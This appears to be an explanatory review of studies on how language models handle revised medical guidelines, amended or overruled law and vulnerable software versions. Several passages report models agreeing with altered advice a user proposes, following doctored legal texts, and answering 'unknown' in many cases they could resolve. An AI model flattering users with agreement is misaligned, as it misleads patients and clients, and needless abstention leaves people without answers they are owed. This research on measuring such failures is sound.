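People often ask a model to confirm advice they have already heard. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested how models respond, using 195 recommendations from current HIV and diabetes guidelines. They wrote an incompatible version of each by hand, for example by changing an age limit or blood sugar threshold, or by replacing "may consider" with "should recommend". A language model then turned each version into 11 patient scenarios, ten of them with a complication such as a patient who has diagnosed themselves. This produced 4,290 scenarios, half with the real advice and half with the altered version. The model under test had to endorse or reject the advice in each.

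GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the altered advice. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B endorsed 92% and rejected 27.8%. The researchers' overall score averages the two rates, so a model that endorsed everything would score 0.50. GPT-4o's 0.65 was the best of the seven models.

They also calculated a conflict ratio, the share of pairs in which a model endorsed both contradictory versions, out of those in which it endorsed at least one. The lowest ratio was 0.34, for the small Ministral 8B, which rejected 80% of the altered advice. Larger models were not consistently better. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 contradicted itself more often than its 7-billion-parameter version in most categories.

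These results are weaker evidence about outdated knowledge than they first appear, because most of the altered recommendations were probably never official advice. A model that accepts an invented age limit has either missed a detail or tends to agree with whatever the user proposes; it has not remembered an old guideline. The researchers appear to have reached a similar view. They first called the test DriftMedQA and wrote of "outdated recommendations", but the version that Wu and colleagues published in November 2025 calls it ConflictMedQA and refers in the abstract to "incorrect recommendations". The tendency to agree still matters for warnings, because if a user asks "It's still 60, isn't it?", a model that tends to say yes is unlikely to mention that the limit may have changed.

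The researchers tried two remedies. For retrieval, they gave the model the two most relevant entries from a database that held only the 195 current recommendations. For preference tuning, they trained the model on pairs of answers, making the one that endorsed the right version more likely and the one that endorsed the wrong version less likely. The conflict ratios for two small models show how the remedies interact:

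| Model | No remedy | Retrieval | Preference tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.34 | 0.40 | not stated | 0.10 |

Retrieval alone made both models contradict themselves more. They read the correct recommendation and then endorsed an altered version of it, perhaps because the two looked so similar. Combining retrieval with tuning worked best, but under easy conditions. The database contained no old documents, and the researchers tuned the models until they had memorised all 195 pairs used in the test scenarios. The researchers did not test how a tuned model would handle a revision it had not trained on.

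### When the model can read the new guideline

Real searches return old and new documents together. Vladika and colleagues added the summary of the first result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, to each of their 512 questions. This raised the scores of five models by 3.2 to 16.2 points, but the best still scored only 42.2 out of 100.

Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two more elaborate systems, ToolUniverse and Biomni, which can run several searches and read the results. With ToolUniverse, GPT-5's accuracy on current advice rose from 79.7% to 85.3%, and its accuracy on historical advice rose from 37.7% to 51.9%. With Biomni, its accuracy on current advice fell to 76.6%. GPT-4.1 changed by about one point in either direction on current advice. (These starting figures are higher than those in the main test, which also included versions of each question with the options rearranged.)

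The researchers blame conflicting search results. In their example, the system was asked about follow-up after treatment for a rare stomach and bowel tumour, and it answered wrongly even though it had found the right Spanish guideline. Another possible reason is that the system never read the recommendation. The search record shows that the entry it retrieved for that guideline was the abstract, which doesn't include follow-up schedules.

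Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, removed the need for models to search for new guidance. In October 2026 they introduced ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 revised recommendations drawn from the guideline histories that Guan and colleagues had assembled. In the main experiment, a model received the old recommendation, the supporting passage from the new guideline, and the year of each. It was asked to write the updated recommendation directly and concisely, without seeing the researchers' own wording of the correct update.

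GPT-5 then graded each answer on three points. An answer recognised the revision if it reflected the direction of the change. It was clinically correct if it was consistent with the new advice. It fully incorporated the revision only if it included every clinically important part, such as who qualifies, the dose, the threshold and the strength of the recommendation. Results for seven of the 14 models, in percent:

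| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2 | 89.2 | 75.9 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.5 | 86.0 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |

Zeng and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first and last columns, which is 20.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some gap is inevitable, since including every detail is harder than getting the direction right. The middle column is more worrying because, even with the new evidence in its prompt, the best model gave clinically incorrect advice in 8.4% of cases. OpenAI now has newer models, which may do better. Going from 4 to 32 billion parameters raised Qwen3's full incorporation by 4.7 points but left the gap almost unchanged. Medical training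 did not help much either, as MedGemma 27B did worse than the general-purpose Phi-4.

Qwen3 4B did not fully incorporate 41.5% of the revisions, but most of its incomplete answers did not contain old advice. It wrongly kept outdated advice in 5.9% of its answers and combined incompatible parts of the old and new advice in 4.5%. Its common errors were leaving out a minor detail or a critical condition, misstating the strength or certainty of the advice, including only part of the revision and naming the wrong group of patients.

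Some of these omissions may come from the request for a concise answer. The longer the new recommendation was, the less likely the model was to include all of it. The model was more likely to include the full recommendation when the old and new versions had similar wording.

Qwen3 4B kept outdated content most often when the new guideline adjusted an existing recommendation instead of introducing a new one. It did so in 10.7% of answers when the strength or certainty of the advice had changed, 10.6% when the advice now covered more patients and 9.2% when it covered fewer, compared with 3.0% for entirely new recommendations. After adjusting for text length and similarity, the odds of keeping old content were 4.4 times as high for changes in strength as for new recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 10.5). Changes to procedures also raised the odds. New recommendations are an easy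 case to compare against, because they have little or no earlier advice to carry over.

The gap between recognising a revision and fully incorporating it was widest for replacements, in which different advice takes over on the same question. The model recognised 94.5% of replacements but fully incorporated only 41.1%. It did best with removals, fully incorporating 72.0%, perhaps because dropping a recommendation leaves few details to get wrong. Each type had only about 75 revisions, and the differences across all 12 types were not statistically significant overall.

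The researchers also told Qwen3 4B to prioritize the new evidence over conflicting old advice. Outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers, mixtures of old and new fell from 4.5% to 2.7%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of answers that fully incorporated the new evidence barely changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could be chance. The instruction is easy to add and worth including because it helps the model drop old advice, but it does little to stop the model from leaving out new conditions.

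GPT-5 had also extracted and verified the revisions, so its mistakes could have affected the grading. Zeng and colleagues therefore asked two surgeons to judge 300 answers, with extra cases from some of the harder categories. The surgeons found that 277 answers recognised the revision, 238 were clinically correct and 156 (52.0%) fully incorporated the revision. GPT-5 was more lenient, accepting 57.3% of the same answers as complete. The surgeons judged the other 144 incomplete, including 61 of the 62 that were clinically incorrect.

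### One revision, four answers

A change in Spanish cancer guidelines shows how these errors would look to a patient. Some people with rectal cancer have treatment to shrink the tumour before surgery, and doctors sometimes find no remaining cancer afterwards (a "complete response"). Under "watch-and-wait", these patients have regular checks instead of an operation. In 2021, the Spanish Society of Medical Oncology and two partner groups said they could not formally recommend watch-and-wait, and reserved it for clinical trials and for individual patients whose cases a team of specialists had reviewed. In their 2025 guideline, they say doctors should present it as an option after a well-documented complete response, because cancer outcomes are comparable to those of surgery.

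The answers below are illustrations, not output from a model:

| Type of answer | What it might say | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Current | "If tests clearly show no remaining cancer, your doctors should offer watch-and-wait as an option. Cancer outcomes are comparable to those of surgery." | Nothing |
| Stale | "Watch-and-wait is not formally recommended. It is for clinical trials and a few selected patients." | This was the advice in 2021 |
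| Mixed | "Outcomes are comparable to those of surgery, so your doctors should offer watch-and-wait as part of a clinical trial." | It joins the 2025 evidence to a 2021 restriction |
| Incomplete | "If the tumour responds well to treatment, your doctors should offer watch-and-wait as an option." | It leaves out the condition that no cancer remains |

An as-of date would help a patient who received the stale answer. If the answer began "Under the Spanish guideline of 2021", the patient could search for a later edition and find one. A date would not help with the mixed answer, because a model that had just read the new guideline would probably cite 2025, and the patient would have no reason to suspect that the trial requirement was four years out of date. The incomplete answer contains nothing outdated, but it may be the most dangerous of the four because it could lead someone who still has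 cancer to consider avoiding surgery. The patient would need the recommendation itself, quoted or linked, to see the mistake in either the mixed or the incomplete answer.

### What multiple-choice scores can tell us about warnings

Multiple-choice results help show how often a model needs to warn its readers. If GPT-5 chooses superseded advice for 15% of revised recommendations, a reader who gets no warning risks getting outdated advice on about 15% of such questions. The rate in conversation could be higher or lower, because the multiple-choice format changes the task in several ways.

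A TempoMed-Bench question names the guideline and its year and lists the new advice among the options. A patient's question includes none of this, so the model must recognise that the date matters and then recall the new advice unaided. The options can also let a model guess the answer without knowing the guideline. In one published example about radiotherapy safety checklists, the current advice is the longest and most thorough option, and one wrong option proposes removing human checks. The title of a paper by Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, raises the same doubt about medical multiple-choice tests in general.

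The scores also don't show whether a model would have qualified its answer. Choosing the old option gets the same mark whether the model would have written "as of the 2021 guideline, but check for a newer edition" or stated the old advice as settled fact. ChronoEvo uses written answers, but its three main grades cover medical content, not whether the answer told the reader to check anything. Such caveats may be rare, since models given false medical evidence in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) mostly accepted it and answered confidently without caveats.

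A direct test would ask questions in a patient's words, without options or dates, and grade each written answer on whether the advice is current and whether it includes a usable warning that it may be out of date. Asking the same questions in multiple-choice form as well would show how far multiple-choice scores can replace grading written answers. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) uses both formats for British public health guidance, with more than 8,000 questions drawn from 687 government documents.

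The test would also need advice that has not changed. TempoMed-Bench, ConflictMedQA, ChronoEvo and the COVID-19 questions contain only recommendations that were revised or altered, so a model that attached a warning to every sentence would look perfect on them. The full Cochrane set could supply the unchanged advice, since it includes 12,122 reviews with no later version. If a model warned as often about those as about the 512 changed verdicts, its warnings would not help readers tell which advice had changed.

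## Law: amended statutes, overruled cases and the date that governs

Patients should normally follow the newest edition of a medical guideline, but the law in force at the time of the events usually governs a legal dispute. A model that only tells people to look up the latest law may therefore send them to the wrong rule.

### Which version applies

German tenants can object to a notice of termination if moving out would cause them hardship. Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the German Civil Code required "written form", which means a signed letter. Since January 1, 2025, it has required only "text form", as the legal publisher Haufe explains, so an email is enough. The old rule is still the correct answer for a tenant who emailed an objection in December 2024, which was invalid, but it is stale for one who sent the same email in February 2025.

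A new rule sometimes applies to earlier events. The same reform introduced text form for commercial leases of more than a year. As Thaler, Aufderhaar and Werthmüller (2025) explain in *Schriftform oder Textform bei langfristigen Mietverträgen*, the change took effect on January 1, 2026 for leases signed before 2025, so it now covers a lease from 2023.

China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in January 2021, but the older law generally still governs earlier events. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the exceptions. The Code can apply to earlier events if it better protects people's rights, or if the old law had no rule on the point. If the parties signed a contract before 2021 and carried it out afterwards, the Code also covers disputes about the later performance.

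A legal staleness signal therefore needs an as-of date as well as a warning, and the reader has to know which event to compare with that date. One sentence would cover both tenants: "If you sent your objection before January 1, 2025, it had to be a signed letter; since then, an email has been enough." If the legislature changes section 574b again in 2028, that sentence will still be right about both of them.

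*NitiBench+* gave 13 open models the sections that Thai courts had relied on, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand today. It scored the answers from 0 to 10 with the marking scheme of the Thai bar examination. With today's text, scores were on average 0.25 points lower if the section had since been amended and 0.79 points lower if it had been repealed. The drop for amended sections came entirely from the 428 questions where the amendment had changed the rule, on which scores fell by 0.45 points. Scores did not fall on the 331 questions where the amendment had changed only the wording.

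In one of the cases, from 2014, a woman claimed her late sister's old-age payment from the social security fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the relevant section of the law did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that uses today's text would conclude that she is entitled to the money. It would cite the same section as the court did, and a reader who sees only the section number couldn't tell that the model had used the wrong version.

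### A German test of amended law

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes a test built from dated versions of six German statutes, including the civil, tax and criminal procedure codes. A language model wrote 697 questions with answers, and two senior law students and a qualified lawyer accepted 312 of them. They rejected questions if the amendment was only editorial or both versions led to the same result. Using the wrong version of a statute should therefore give the wrong answer to an accepted question.

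The 115 post-cutoff questions describe events after November 1, 2024, such as a tenant emailing an objection on February 20, 2025, and their answers depend on an amendment that the tested models were too old to have learned. Another 113 questions require an older version of a single provision. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. The order was unlawful because the exception that removed the need to ask a judge in traffic cases took effect only that August. The last 84 questions also concern older law but combine several provisions.

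The researchers tested each model in four settings. It answered from memory, with web search, or with one of two retrieval systems that filtered statutes by date. Another model then scored the outcome, the reasoning, the legal basis and the version applied. A legal expert scored 192 of the answers independently and mostly agreed. These are the percentages of post-cutoff answers that got full marks, with the number of refusals:

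| Model and setting | Outcome | Reasoning | Version | Refusals (of 115) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, memory | 40.0 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 47.0 | 3.5 | 16.5 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, date filter and similarity search | 83.5 | 49.6 | 74.8 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, date filter and table of contents | 83.5 | 46.1 | 73.0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, memory | 24.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 22 |
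| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63.5 | 17.4 | 55.7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, date filter and similarity search | 87.0 | 51.3 | 70.4 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, date filter and table of contents | 83.5 | 49.6 | 71.3 | 2 |

ChatGPT-5.1's score of 40% from memory is worse than it looks, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer and guessing would get about half of those right. The 0% for reasoning is a little harsh, since it counts only full marks. The model's average reasoning score was about 0.2 out of 1.

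Some correct answers may have come from advance knowledge. According to the Bundesrat's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), the Bundestag passed the reform of section 574b on September 26, 2024. The reform took effect three months later, so the change was known in advance, which is rare for medical guidelines. A model trained between those dates could have told a tenant both the rule then in force and the date it would change.

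The refusals are the only evidence about signalling in this test. The prompt instructed the models to rely solely on the legal texts provided and gave them a sentence to use if the information was insufficient. In the memory setting, no texts were provided, so a model following the prompt literally would have used that sentence every time. ChatGPT-5.1 never used it. Every question also described events after the model's training data ended, so the dates alone justified a warning, even if the model knew nothing of the amendment.

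Claude Sonnet 3.7's 22 refusals do not show that it had noticed the law might have changed. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 refused at a similar rate, 25 out of 113, on the questions about a single older provision. Prior and colleagues counted only refusals when they concluded that the models rarely signalled uncertainty. As in the medical tests, a caveat beside the old rule would not have changed the score.

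### Filtering by date

Both retrieval systems first find the date in the question with a simple text pattern. They then discard every version of a provision that was not in force on that date, and the model names the statute that probably applies. One system searches the remaining text for the six passages closest in meaning to the question. The other shows the model the statute's table of contents and lets it choose. Either way, the model receives the full text of the selected provisions before it answers. For the tenant's email of February 2025, the date filter removes the old section 574b, so the model can't pick it by mistake.

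A web search leaves that choice to the model, which may find the current text, an old commentary, or both. The percentages of correct outcomes on the 113 questions about a single older provision show the difference:

| Model | Memory | Web search | Date filter and similarity search | Date filter and table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4 | 63.7 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
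| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37.2 | 39.8 | 50.4 | 44.2 |

Web search helped Claude a great deal but hardly helped the other two. It worked better for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones, probably because search tools favour current pages.

The two filtered systems had similar results, which suggests that getting the right period matters more than how the system searches within it. But both searched a clean collection of statutes, while the web tools searched the whole internet, so the filter may not explain all of the filtered systems' advantage. Prior and colleagues report that accuracy dropped substantially when they removed the filter for some of the questions, but they don't say by how much.

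*NitiBench+* isolates the filter's effect better because it tested the models using the same search tool with and without the filter. Filtering by the date of the decision raised the average score by 0.47 points on repealed law and 0.11 on amended law, and made almost no difference where the law had not changed. Several of the models rarely searched, but Muse Glimmer 30B, which searched often, gained 1.51 points on repealed law.

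An unfiltered search can also make a wrong answer look better supported. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) describes a question about the standard French corporate tax rate for financial years starting in 2018. The model answered 25% from memory, and 25% again after retrieving the current tax code. With retrieval restricted to the 2018 version, it gave the correct rate of 33⅓%. A reader who followed the citation in the second answer would have found an official text that confirmed the wrong figure.

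A date filter needs a date, and a question such as "Can I object by email?" doesn't contain one, so the software has to ask or assume that the user means today. It may also filter by the wrong date. For the 2023 commercial lease, using the date of signature would discard the rule that has applied since January 2026.

The filter also needs a copy of every past version. Germany has no official machine-readable collection of past versions, so Prior and colleagues used a private website. Using a model to reconstruct them from amending acts would be risky. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a test in which models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

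On the questions about a single older provision, ChatGPT-5.2 refused to answer once when working from memory, but 11 and 15 times with the two filtered retrieval systems. Having a text to compare with the question may have made it easier for the model to recognise that something was missing.

### Choosing the newest law by default

The German questions are short and usually depend on one event. Real disputes can involve events spread over years, so part of the task is deciding which one determines the applicable law. Huang and colleagues tested this with 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. Courts had decided half of them under the old statutes and half under the Civil Code. The model receives the facts and claims, but not the court's reasoning, and lists the provisions that apply.

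The score is the number of provisions the model gets right, including the version, divided by the number that either the model or the court listed. If each lists four and they agree on two, the score is 2 out of 6, or 0.33. The researchers ran the models on samples of 100 cases of each kind. They also repeated the old-law cases with a short reminder to pay attention to the timing of events and to retroactivity, which did not say which law to choose. These are the results for five of the nine models, all with extended reasoning switched on:

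| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Between 69% and 94% of each model's errors came from applying the Civil Code where the older law governed. The models had the necessary knowledge. All nine identified the statute a provision came from at least 88% of the time, and they correctly answered more than 80% of abstract questions about which law applies. They mostly failed because they didn't check which law applied unless prompted, which explains why a reminder that stated no rule helped so much. The reminder did little for most models when reasoning was switched off.

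Newer models do better but still score lower on old-law cases than on new-law cases. With reasoning on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 0.33 and 0.41 on old-law cases and Claude Opus 5.5 between 0.28 and 0.32, compared with 0.67 to 0.74 on new-law cases. More reasoning did not reliably help.

In the medical tests, models often gave older advice when newer advice applied, but here they applied the newer law when the older law governed. Both errors may occur because a model defaults to the version it has learned best, whatever date the question calls for. The Civil Code was several years old when these models were trained, and people had written about it extensively. The direction of the error affects which warning is useful. If a model has wrongly applied the Civil Code to a guarantee from 2016, telling the reader to check for newer law will not help them find the mistake.

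Much of the Civil Code repeats the statutes it replaced, so some of these errors probably don't change the result, as with the Thai amendments that changed only the wording.

Huang and colleagues also used entropy to measure how unsure four open models were at the points in their reasoning where they mentioned legal versions. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next words. With the reminder, the smallest Qwen3 model's score rose from 0.02 to 0.37, and its entropy from 0.32 to 0.43. The other three models also became more accurate and less certain. Without the reminder, the models were more certain about which version applied than they should have been. Readers would not have seen this uncertainty, because the prompt asked for a plain list of provisions.

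An as-of date helps the reader only if it is correct. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models which version of a Chinese statute was in force on a given date, and the best score was 61%. On questions about whether a named version was in force on that date, the best score was 93%, although guessing would get about half right. The most common error on the first task was to name the right statute but omit the version label or give the wrong one. A version date that a model supplies from memory therefore needs checking.

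### Overruled cases

When a court overrules an earlier decision, the text of that decision stays the same. Lawyers therefore use citators, commercial services such as Shepard's and KeyCite whose editors track how later courts have treated each case. A later court may also criticise a decision or find that it does not fit new facts, as *Validate Your Authority* (2026) explains. This weakens the decision without overruling it.

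Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested the clearest kind of legal change by giving five models the full text of each of 236 US Supreme Court decisions that explicitly overruled earlier ones. The first task was to name the overruled case or cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 173 decisions and GPT-5 for 168. GPT-5 did much better on decisions since 1954 (82%) than on those before 1882 (35%), though only 17 decisions were that old.

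The second task asked directly whether the later case had overruled the earlier one. The model could answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and the right answer was always "true":

| Model | True (correct) | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 178 | 55 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 5 | 131 |

GPT-5 was much more accurate than Gemini overall, but 55 times it reported an overruled precedent as not overruled, with no warning that a lawyer should check. Gemini made that mistake only five times, and when it gave a definite answer, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-5. However, Gemini gave no definite answer in 131 cases, which a lawyer would have had to check by hand.

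Many of those 131 "unknown" answers were unnecessary. Gemini had correctly named the overruled cases for 173 decisions in the first task, so it must have answered "unknown" for at least 68 of them. Its abstentions evidently depended on how the researchers worded the question as well as on what it could find in the text. The study also can't measure how often a model would wrongly call a valid precedent overruled, because it includes no valid precedents. And since the models were given the overruling decision, the results concern how well they read rather than whether their knowledge was out of date.

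More often, the model lacks the decision that matters. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models a passage from a US court opinion and asked which of five holdings, or legal conclusions, the court was citing. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the correct answer. Six language models, set to reason as little as possible, still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate, and it got 88% right when the correct holding was always available. Similarly, a model whose training ended before a ruling has only older cases to choose from, and it will probably offer the closest one.

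### Following whatever the text says

One European Union act can amend or repeal another, but it can also extend it, correct it or implicitly make it obsolete. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of EU acts, covering seven such relationships. One question is which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on December 30, 1983. A new regulation had just replaced the quota rules for saithe, but herring remained under an older one.

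Models answered from memory, then with the two real acts, and then with altered versions that pointed to a wrong answer. For the fishing question, the altered text moved the herring provisions to a less obvious place and stated that the new regulation replaced "all temporary arrangements". OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 62.6% from memory, 92.5% with the real acts and 13.4% with the altered ones. Guessing would score 25%. So the model answered about half the questions correctly from memory but wrongly with the altered acts. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B gained less from the real acts, scoring 68.0% with them and 31.8% with the altered ones.

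Molfetta and colleagues call this sycophancy towards citations, which is a little unfair, since a lawyer might well follow a skilfully forged regulation too. Four of their seven models did even worse with altered medical texts, although the researchers suggest that the weakness is most acute in law. More usefully, they found that the models followed the documents despite being prompted to watch for misleading details. An outdated regulation in search results looks just as official as a current one, so models may follow it just as readily, though the study did not test this.

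It also did not test whether the models would have warned users, because each question had four options and none let the model express doubt. An extra option for reporting a conflict between the documents and the model's own knowledge would have shown whether GPT-OSS-120B could flag the conflict on questions it had first answered correctly.

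## Software versions and security advisories

A released version of a program can turn out to have flaws even though its code hasn't changed, just as a court judgment can be overruled while its text stays the same. Unlike law, software has free public databases that list the versions with known flaws, and a program can search them in seconds. A model that recommends a version from memory doesn't check these databases.

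### How a sound version becomes unsafe

Programmers build most software from libraries, which are packages of code that other people write and maintain. Each release of a library has a version number. Programmers can let a project use any recent release or pin the library to one exact version. In Python, the line "cryptography==41.0.3" in a requirements.txt file pins an encryption library to version 41.0.3. Pinning makes a program behave the same way on every machine, but it also keeps security fixes out until somebody changes the number.

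Within a few months, that version of the cryptography library was known to have two security flaws. According to Docker's *GHSA-v8gr-m533-ghj9*, the ready-built copies of versions 2.5 to 41.0.3 include a flawed copy of OpenSSL, another encryption library, whose maintainers issued their advisory on September 8, 2023. On November 27, *PyCA cryptography 41.0.6 released* (Kehrer, 2023) announced a fix for a separate fault that could crash a program when it loaded certain certificate files. GitLab lists every version from 3.1 until the fix in 41.0.6 as affected. As with Log4j, both faults were already in the code, but a model whose training text ended in August 2023 could not have learned about either advisory.

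OSV's *CVE-2023-49083* (2023), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the second fault 5.9 out of 10 (medium), while TuxCare's *CVE-2023-49083* (2023), from a security company, rates it 7.5 (high). The scores differ because the two scorers disagree about how hard the fault would be to exploit. Neither score reflects how a particular project uses the library. A program that never loads such certificate files is at little risk from this fault, so a match between a version and a CVE record is a reason to check but doesn't prove the program is in danger.

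### Versions from memory: the PinTrace study

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) is the first large study of the library versions that models choose. Its test set, PinTrace, contains 1,000 Python questions posted on Stack Overflow between 2020 and 2025. The questions involve 267 libraries, all of which have had at least one known vulnerability. Ten models answered each question in two modes. In the inline mode, the model wrote a version number in a comment beside each library its code used. In the explicit mode, it wrote a separate requirements.txt file. The researchers then looked up every version in OSV's records as of February 2026.

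In one example, a model wrote working code that used version 41.0.3 of the Python package cryptography. That version installs without an error message but has seven known vulnerabilities.

The format strongly affected whether models gave a version. GPT-5.4 gave one for 95.18% of its library mentions in the inline mode and 6.45% in the explicit mode. Across the ten models, the rate ranged from 26.83% to 95.18% in the inline mode and from 6.45% to 59.19% in the explicit mode. Leaving out the version is often safer, since the installer then fetches the newest compatible release.

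In the inline mode, between 36.70% and 55.70% of each model's tasks included at least one version with a known vulnerability. Between 62.75% and 74.51% of the vulnerable versions had a high or critical rating.

Those counts include some versions that no model chose. Where a model gave no version number, the researchers filled in the newest release as of February 2026, and some of those releases had known vulnerabilities. This probably explains why the most common vulnerable version in the results is Django 6.0.1, which is newer than most of the models' training data. In the explicit mode, GPT-5.4 gave a version for only about 176 library mentions but has 427 vulnerable versions in the results, so the researchers must have filled in at least 251 of them. The inline results are much less affected, since the researchers filled in at most 115 of GPT-5.4's 827 vulnerable versions. The inline results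 are less informative about Qwen3-30B, which had the lowest exposure but gave a version for only about a quarter of its library mentions.

### Older than the cutoff

GPT-5.4 has a training cutoff of August 2025, but the median version it chose came out about 16 months before that. Across the ten models, the median lag ranged from 9 months for Kimi-K2.5 to 31 months for Qwen3.5-397B.

Both ends of that range are uncertain because Wang and colleagues had to rely on the cutoffs those two models reported, and the same method puts GPT-OSS-120B's cutoff about two years too early. Kimi-K2.5 reported a cutoff of April 2024 but also named 95 versions released after that date. The researchers think it extrapolated these from earlier version numbers, but its cutoff may be later than it reported, in which case its lag is longer than nine months. The estimate for GPT-5.4's lag is more reliable because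 OpenAI publishes the model's cutoff.

Depending on the model, between 72.27% and 91.37% of the vulnerabilities affecting its chosen versions were disclosed before its training cutoff. A warning based on the cutoff alone would not cover them. A programmer warned that GPT-5.4's knowledge ends in August 2025 may look only for advisories issued since then and overlook one from 2024. A more useful warning would be that the recommended version is from early 2024 and needs checking against all advisories for that version.

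The most likely cause is again the predominance of older text in the training data, in this case tutorials and project files that name long-established versions. Requests, a library for fetching web pages, has had more than 50 releases, but 75% of the version numbers the models gave for it were 2.31.0. Two Qwen3 models with the same cutoff but very different sizes had similar lags of 19 and 21 months. The test questions may have increased the lag, because three-quarters of them date from 2020 to 2022 and some contain code from that time.

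About 11% of the inline version numbers did not match any published release. For example, several models specified version 4.8.0 of an image-processing library whose version numbers have a fourth part, such as 4.8.0.74. A programmer discovers this kind of error at once because the installation fails, unlike the problem with cryptography 41.0.3. Very old versions can also fail visibly. In a separate set of tasks, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers passed installation and a basic code check under Python 3.10, but only 34% did under Python 3.12, which had dropped a component that many older libraries need.

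### Instructions and supplied versions

The researchers then tried to reduce the number of vulnerable versions without retraining the models. One remedy was an instruction to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities. The other was a list giving the newest vulnerability-free release of each library, or the release with the fewest known vulnerabilities if none was free of them. The table shows the percentage of tasks with at least one vulnerable version, in the inline mode:

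| Model | No remedy | Safety instruction | Supplied versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2 | 44.0 | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7 | 51.9 | 15.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.4 | 49.4 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.7 | 36.8 | 23.0 |

The instruction made almost no difference. A short reminder had helped models choose the right version of Chinese law, but those models already knew the rules for choosing. Here, a model would have to recall which of thousands of version numbers appear in which advisories. It may have read the advisory and the version number in different documents without learning the connection between them.

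Supplying the versions worked much better, partly because the researchers took the list of versions from the same records they used for scoring. Some risk remained because 8.67% of the libraries had no vulnerability-free release and models added libraries that were not on the list. Supplying the versions also made the code more likely to run. On a set of programming tasks with automatic tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate rose from 7% to 46%. Adding descriptions of each library's functions to the prompt brought little further benefit.

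A programmer who finds a vulnerable version can't always fix it with a small upgrade. Wang and colleagues report that 95% of the vulnerable versions had no vulnerability-free release in the same major series, such as 41.x, so avoiding vulnerabilities would require a larger upgrade that might break existing code. This standard is strict, because a series is ruled out if each of its releases has even one minor vulnerability on record. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, required only a release that patched the vulnerability in question. By that measure, 37% of the vulnerable versions that coding agents had chosen in real projects needed a major upgrade, compared with 13% of those that people had chosen.

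### Deprecated interfaces

A library's application programming interface (API), the set of functions it offers to other programs, also changes. When maintainers deprecate a function, they keep it working for a while but tell people to use something else, and they may later remove it. In PyTorch, a machine-learning library, "torch.svd" is deprecated in favor of "torch.linalg.svd".

Old usage remains in public code, and so in training text, long after the replacement appears. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of deprecated calls. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an early measurement that found 37.4% of GPT-3.5's API calls were to deprecated functions.

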